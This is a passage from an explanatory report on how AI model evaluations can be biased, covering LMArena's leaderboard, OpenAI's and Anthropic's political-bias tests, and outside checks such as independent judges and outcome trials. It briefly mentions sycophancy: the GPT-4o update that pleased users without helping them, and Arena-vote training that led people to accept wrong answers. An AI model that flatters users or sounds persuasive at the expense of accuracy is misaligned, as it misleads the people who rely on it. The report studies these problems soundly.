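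LMArena plans to say more clearly when it retires models. If a company tested more than ten versions in parallel, it also plans to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 new votes. The second change would reduce the effect of luck, but it would not address the objection in *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), which concludes that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users. Singh and colleagues' evidence does not establish this, since it concerns selection and access to data. Wen and colleagues' results support the objection more directly, because training a model on the Arena's votes made people accept more wrong answers.

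### How OpenAI and Anthropic tested their own political bias

With political bias, a developer often has to define the right answer as well as measure it. OpenAI and Anthropic each published such a test in late 2025:

| Decision | OpenAI, October 2025 | Anthropic, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | OpenAI's own set of about 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles | Anthropic's own set of 1,350 pairs of requests, covering 150 topics from opposing sides |
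| Definition of neutrality | OpenAI's Model Spec | Equal depth, engagement and quality, as defined by Anthropic |
| Main judge | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Models tested | Four from OpenAI | Two from Anthropic and four from rivals |
| Check on the judge | Model answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard | Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and a comparison with human graders |

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) scores each answer from 0 to 1 for faults such as stating a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side or amplifying the user's anger. OpenAI reports that its GPT-5 models were about 30% less biased than GPT-4o and o3. The models did worst on emotionally charged prompts, especially liberal ones.

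OpenAI used its own rules as the standard in both training and testing, and GPT-5 thinking graded its own answers as well as those of the older models. GPT-5's better results could come from a real improvement or from the grader's preference for its own answers. OpenAI doesn't report any ratings of the same answers by another company's model or by people outside OpenAI.

It also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show any political bias. The rate in political conversations could be much higher, because most prompts have nothing to do with politics. If one in 1,000 responses were to a politically slanted prompt, 0.01% of all responses would equal 10% of the responses to those prompts.

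Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compares a model's answers to opposing requests, such as to argue for the Democratic and the Republican approach to healthcare. A model that writes three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other gets a low score. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic chose tasks that, according to its *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, represent common ways people might ask Claude for help.

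The two definitions can conflict. Suppose a model endorses the anger of a liberal user and a conservative user with equal enthusiasm. It could do well on Anthropic's test, because it treats both sides alike, but OpenAI's test would penalise both answers. A developer could therefore improve on one measure and get worse on the other while running both tests correctly.

Two rivals scored slightly higher than either Claude model in Anthropic's ranking, so the results can't be explained simply by a judge favouring models from its own family. But Anthropic had trained Claude to discuss politics according to ideals similar to those the evaluation measures, and it tested Claude with a system prompt that asked for this behaviour, while testing GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can affect the results appreciably, so the six-point gap between Opus 4.1 and GPT-5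 may partly reflect this difference in set-up.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on whether a pair of answers was even-handed 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar evaluation. Anthropic takes this as evidence that the choice of judge made little difference, but two models can agree because they share a bias, and both were applying Anthropic's definition of even-handedness. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, the judges differed most over Llama 4's answers. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer, though polite and neutral, didn't do what the user had asked.

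Anthropic's test has the stronger safeguards because the company included rivals' models, used a competitor's model as a second judge, and published the prompts and grading instructions. Outsiders can rerun the test with other judges or replace the definition. But developers can now train on the prompts.

Both companies also have a commercial reason to look neutral. Fortune (2025) placed Anthropic's announcement in the context of the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI", and vendors can use evaluations to help show that they comply with the president's executive order. This makes checks by people with no stake in the outcome more valuable, although it doesn't make the results false.

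### Checks from outside

Verifiable answers offer the clearest check. If a program's score depends only on passing a complete set of tests, a judge's preference for confident code comments cannot affect it. In He and colleagues' experiment, a new way of choosing prompts raised scores from Arena-Hard's model judge but not on LiveBench's checkable answers. But incomplete tests can create a new bias, as happened with the programs that passed only simple tests. Most requests for advice, stories or political explanations also have no answer key.

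A developer can have experts check the facts in a small sample of answers, without a time limit. Hosking and colleagues checked some answers themselves, so they could see that crowdworkers were missing errors in confident ones. But experts who also like a confident tone may still overrate confident answers when they judge overall quality.

Prompts from outside the developer reveal weaknesses that the developer's own prompts miss. A tenants' advice service, for example, would probably ask about landlords' letters in ways the developer hadn't considered. But new prompts don't correct for the judges' tastes, and they lose their value once a developer has trained on similar ones. Keeping some prompts private delays this loss, but outsiders then have to trust whoever selected them.

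Independent judges help most when they are likely to have different biases. In the example at the start of this section, the model won 70% of comparisons because its style added 0.85. If a second panel had no preference about style, the model would win only 50% of that panel's comparisons, and the developer would know to look for a cause. If the model won 70% with both panels, it might be better, or the panels might have the same taste.

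Judges from opposing political parties would be expected to err in opposite directions, so agreement between them is more informative than agreement within one party. Harrison (2025), writing for Stanford's business school, describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats perceived a left-leaning slant in several popular chatbots' answers on contentious topics. This shared perception doesn't prove bias, because an accurate answer may look slanted to both parties when the evidence favours one side. OpenAI says in *Intellectual freedom by design* that it has held feedback sessions with users and organisations across the political spectrum. Such sessions can expose objections to its definition but don't produce a comparable score.

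The most direct way to check whether a model helps users is to measure what happens to them afterwards. A developer could randomly assign people to two models and find out a month later whether their sleep had improved or a repaired program still worked. Clicks are a poor substitute. In OpenAI's test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, for example, they showed whether people liked an answer, not whether it helped them.

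Outcomes take longer to measure, and detecting small improvements requires large trials. If one model solves a problem for 60% of users and another for 62%, a trial would need about 9,300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. People who never report back can also bias the result. A trial that follows only users would miss harm to others, such as a tenant who loses a deposit because the landlord used a model to write a persuasive but wrong letter.
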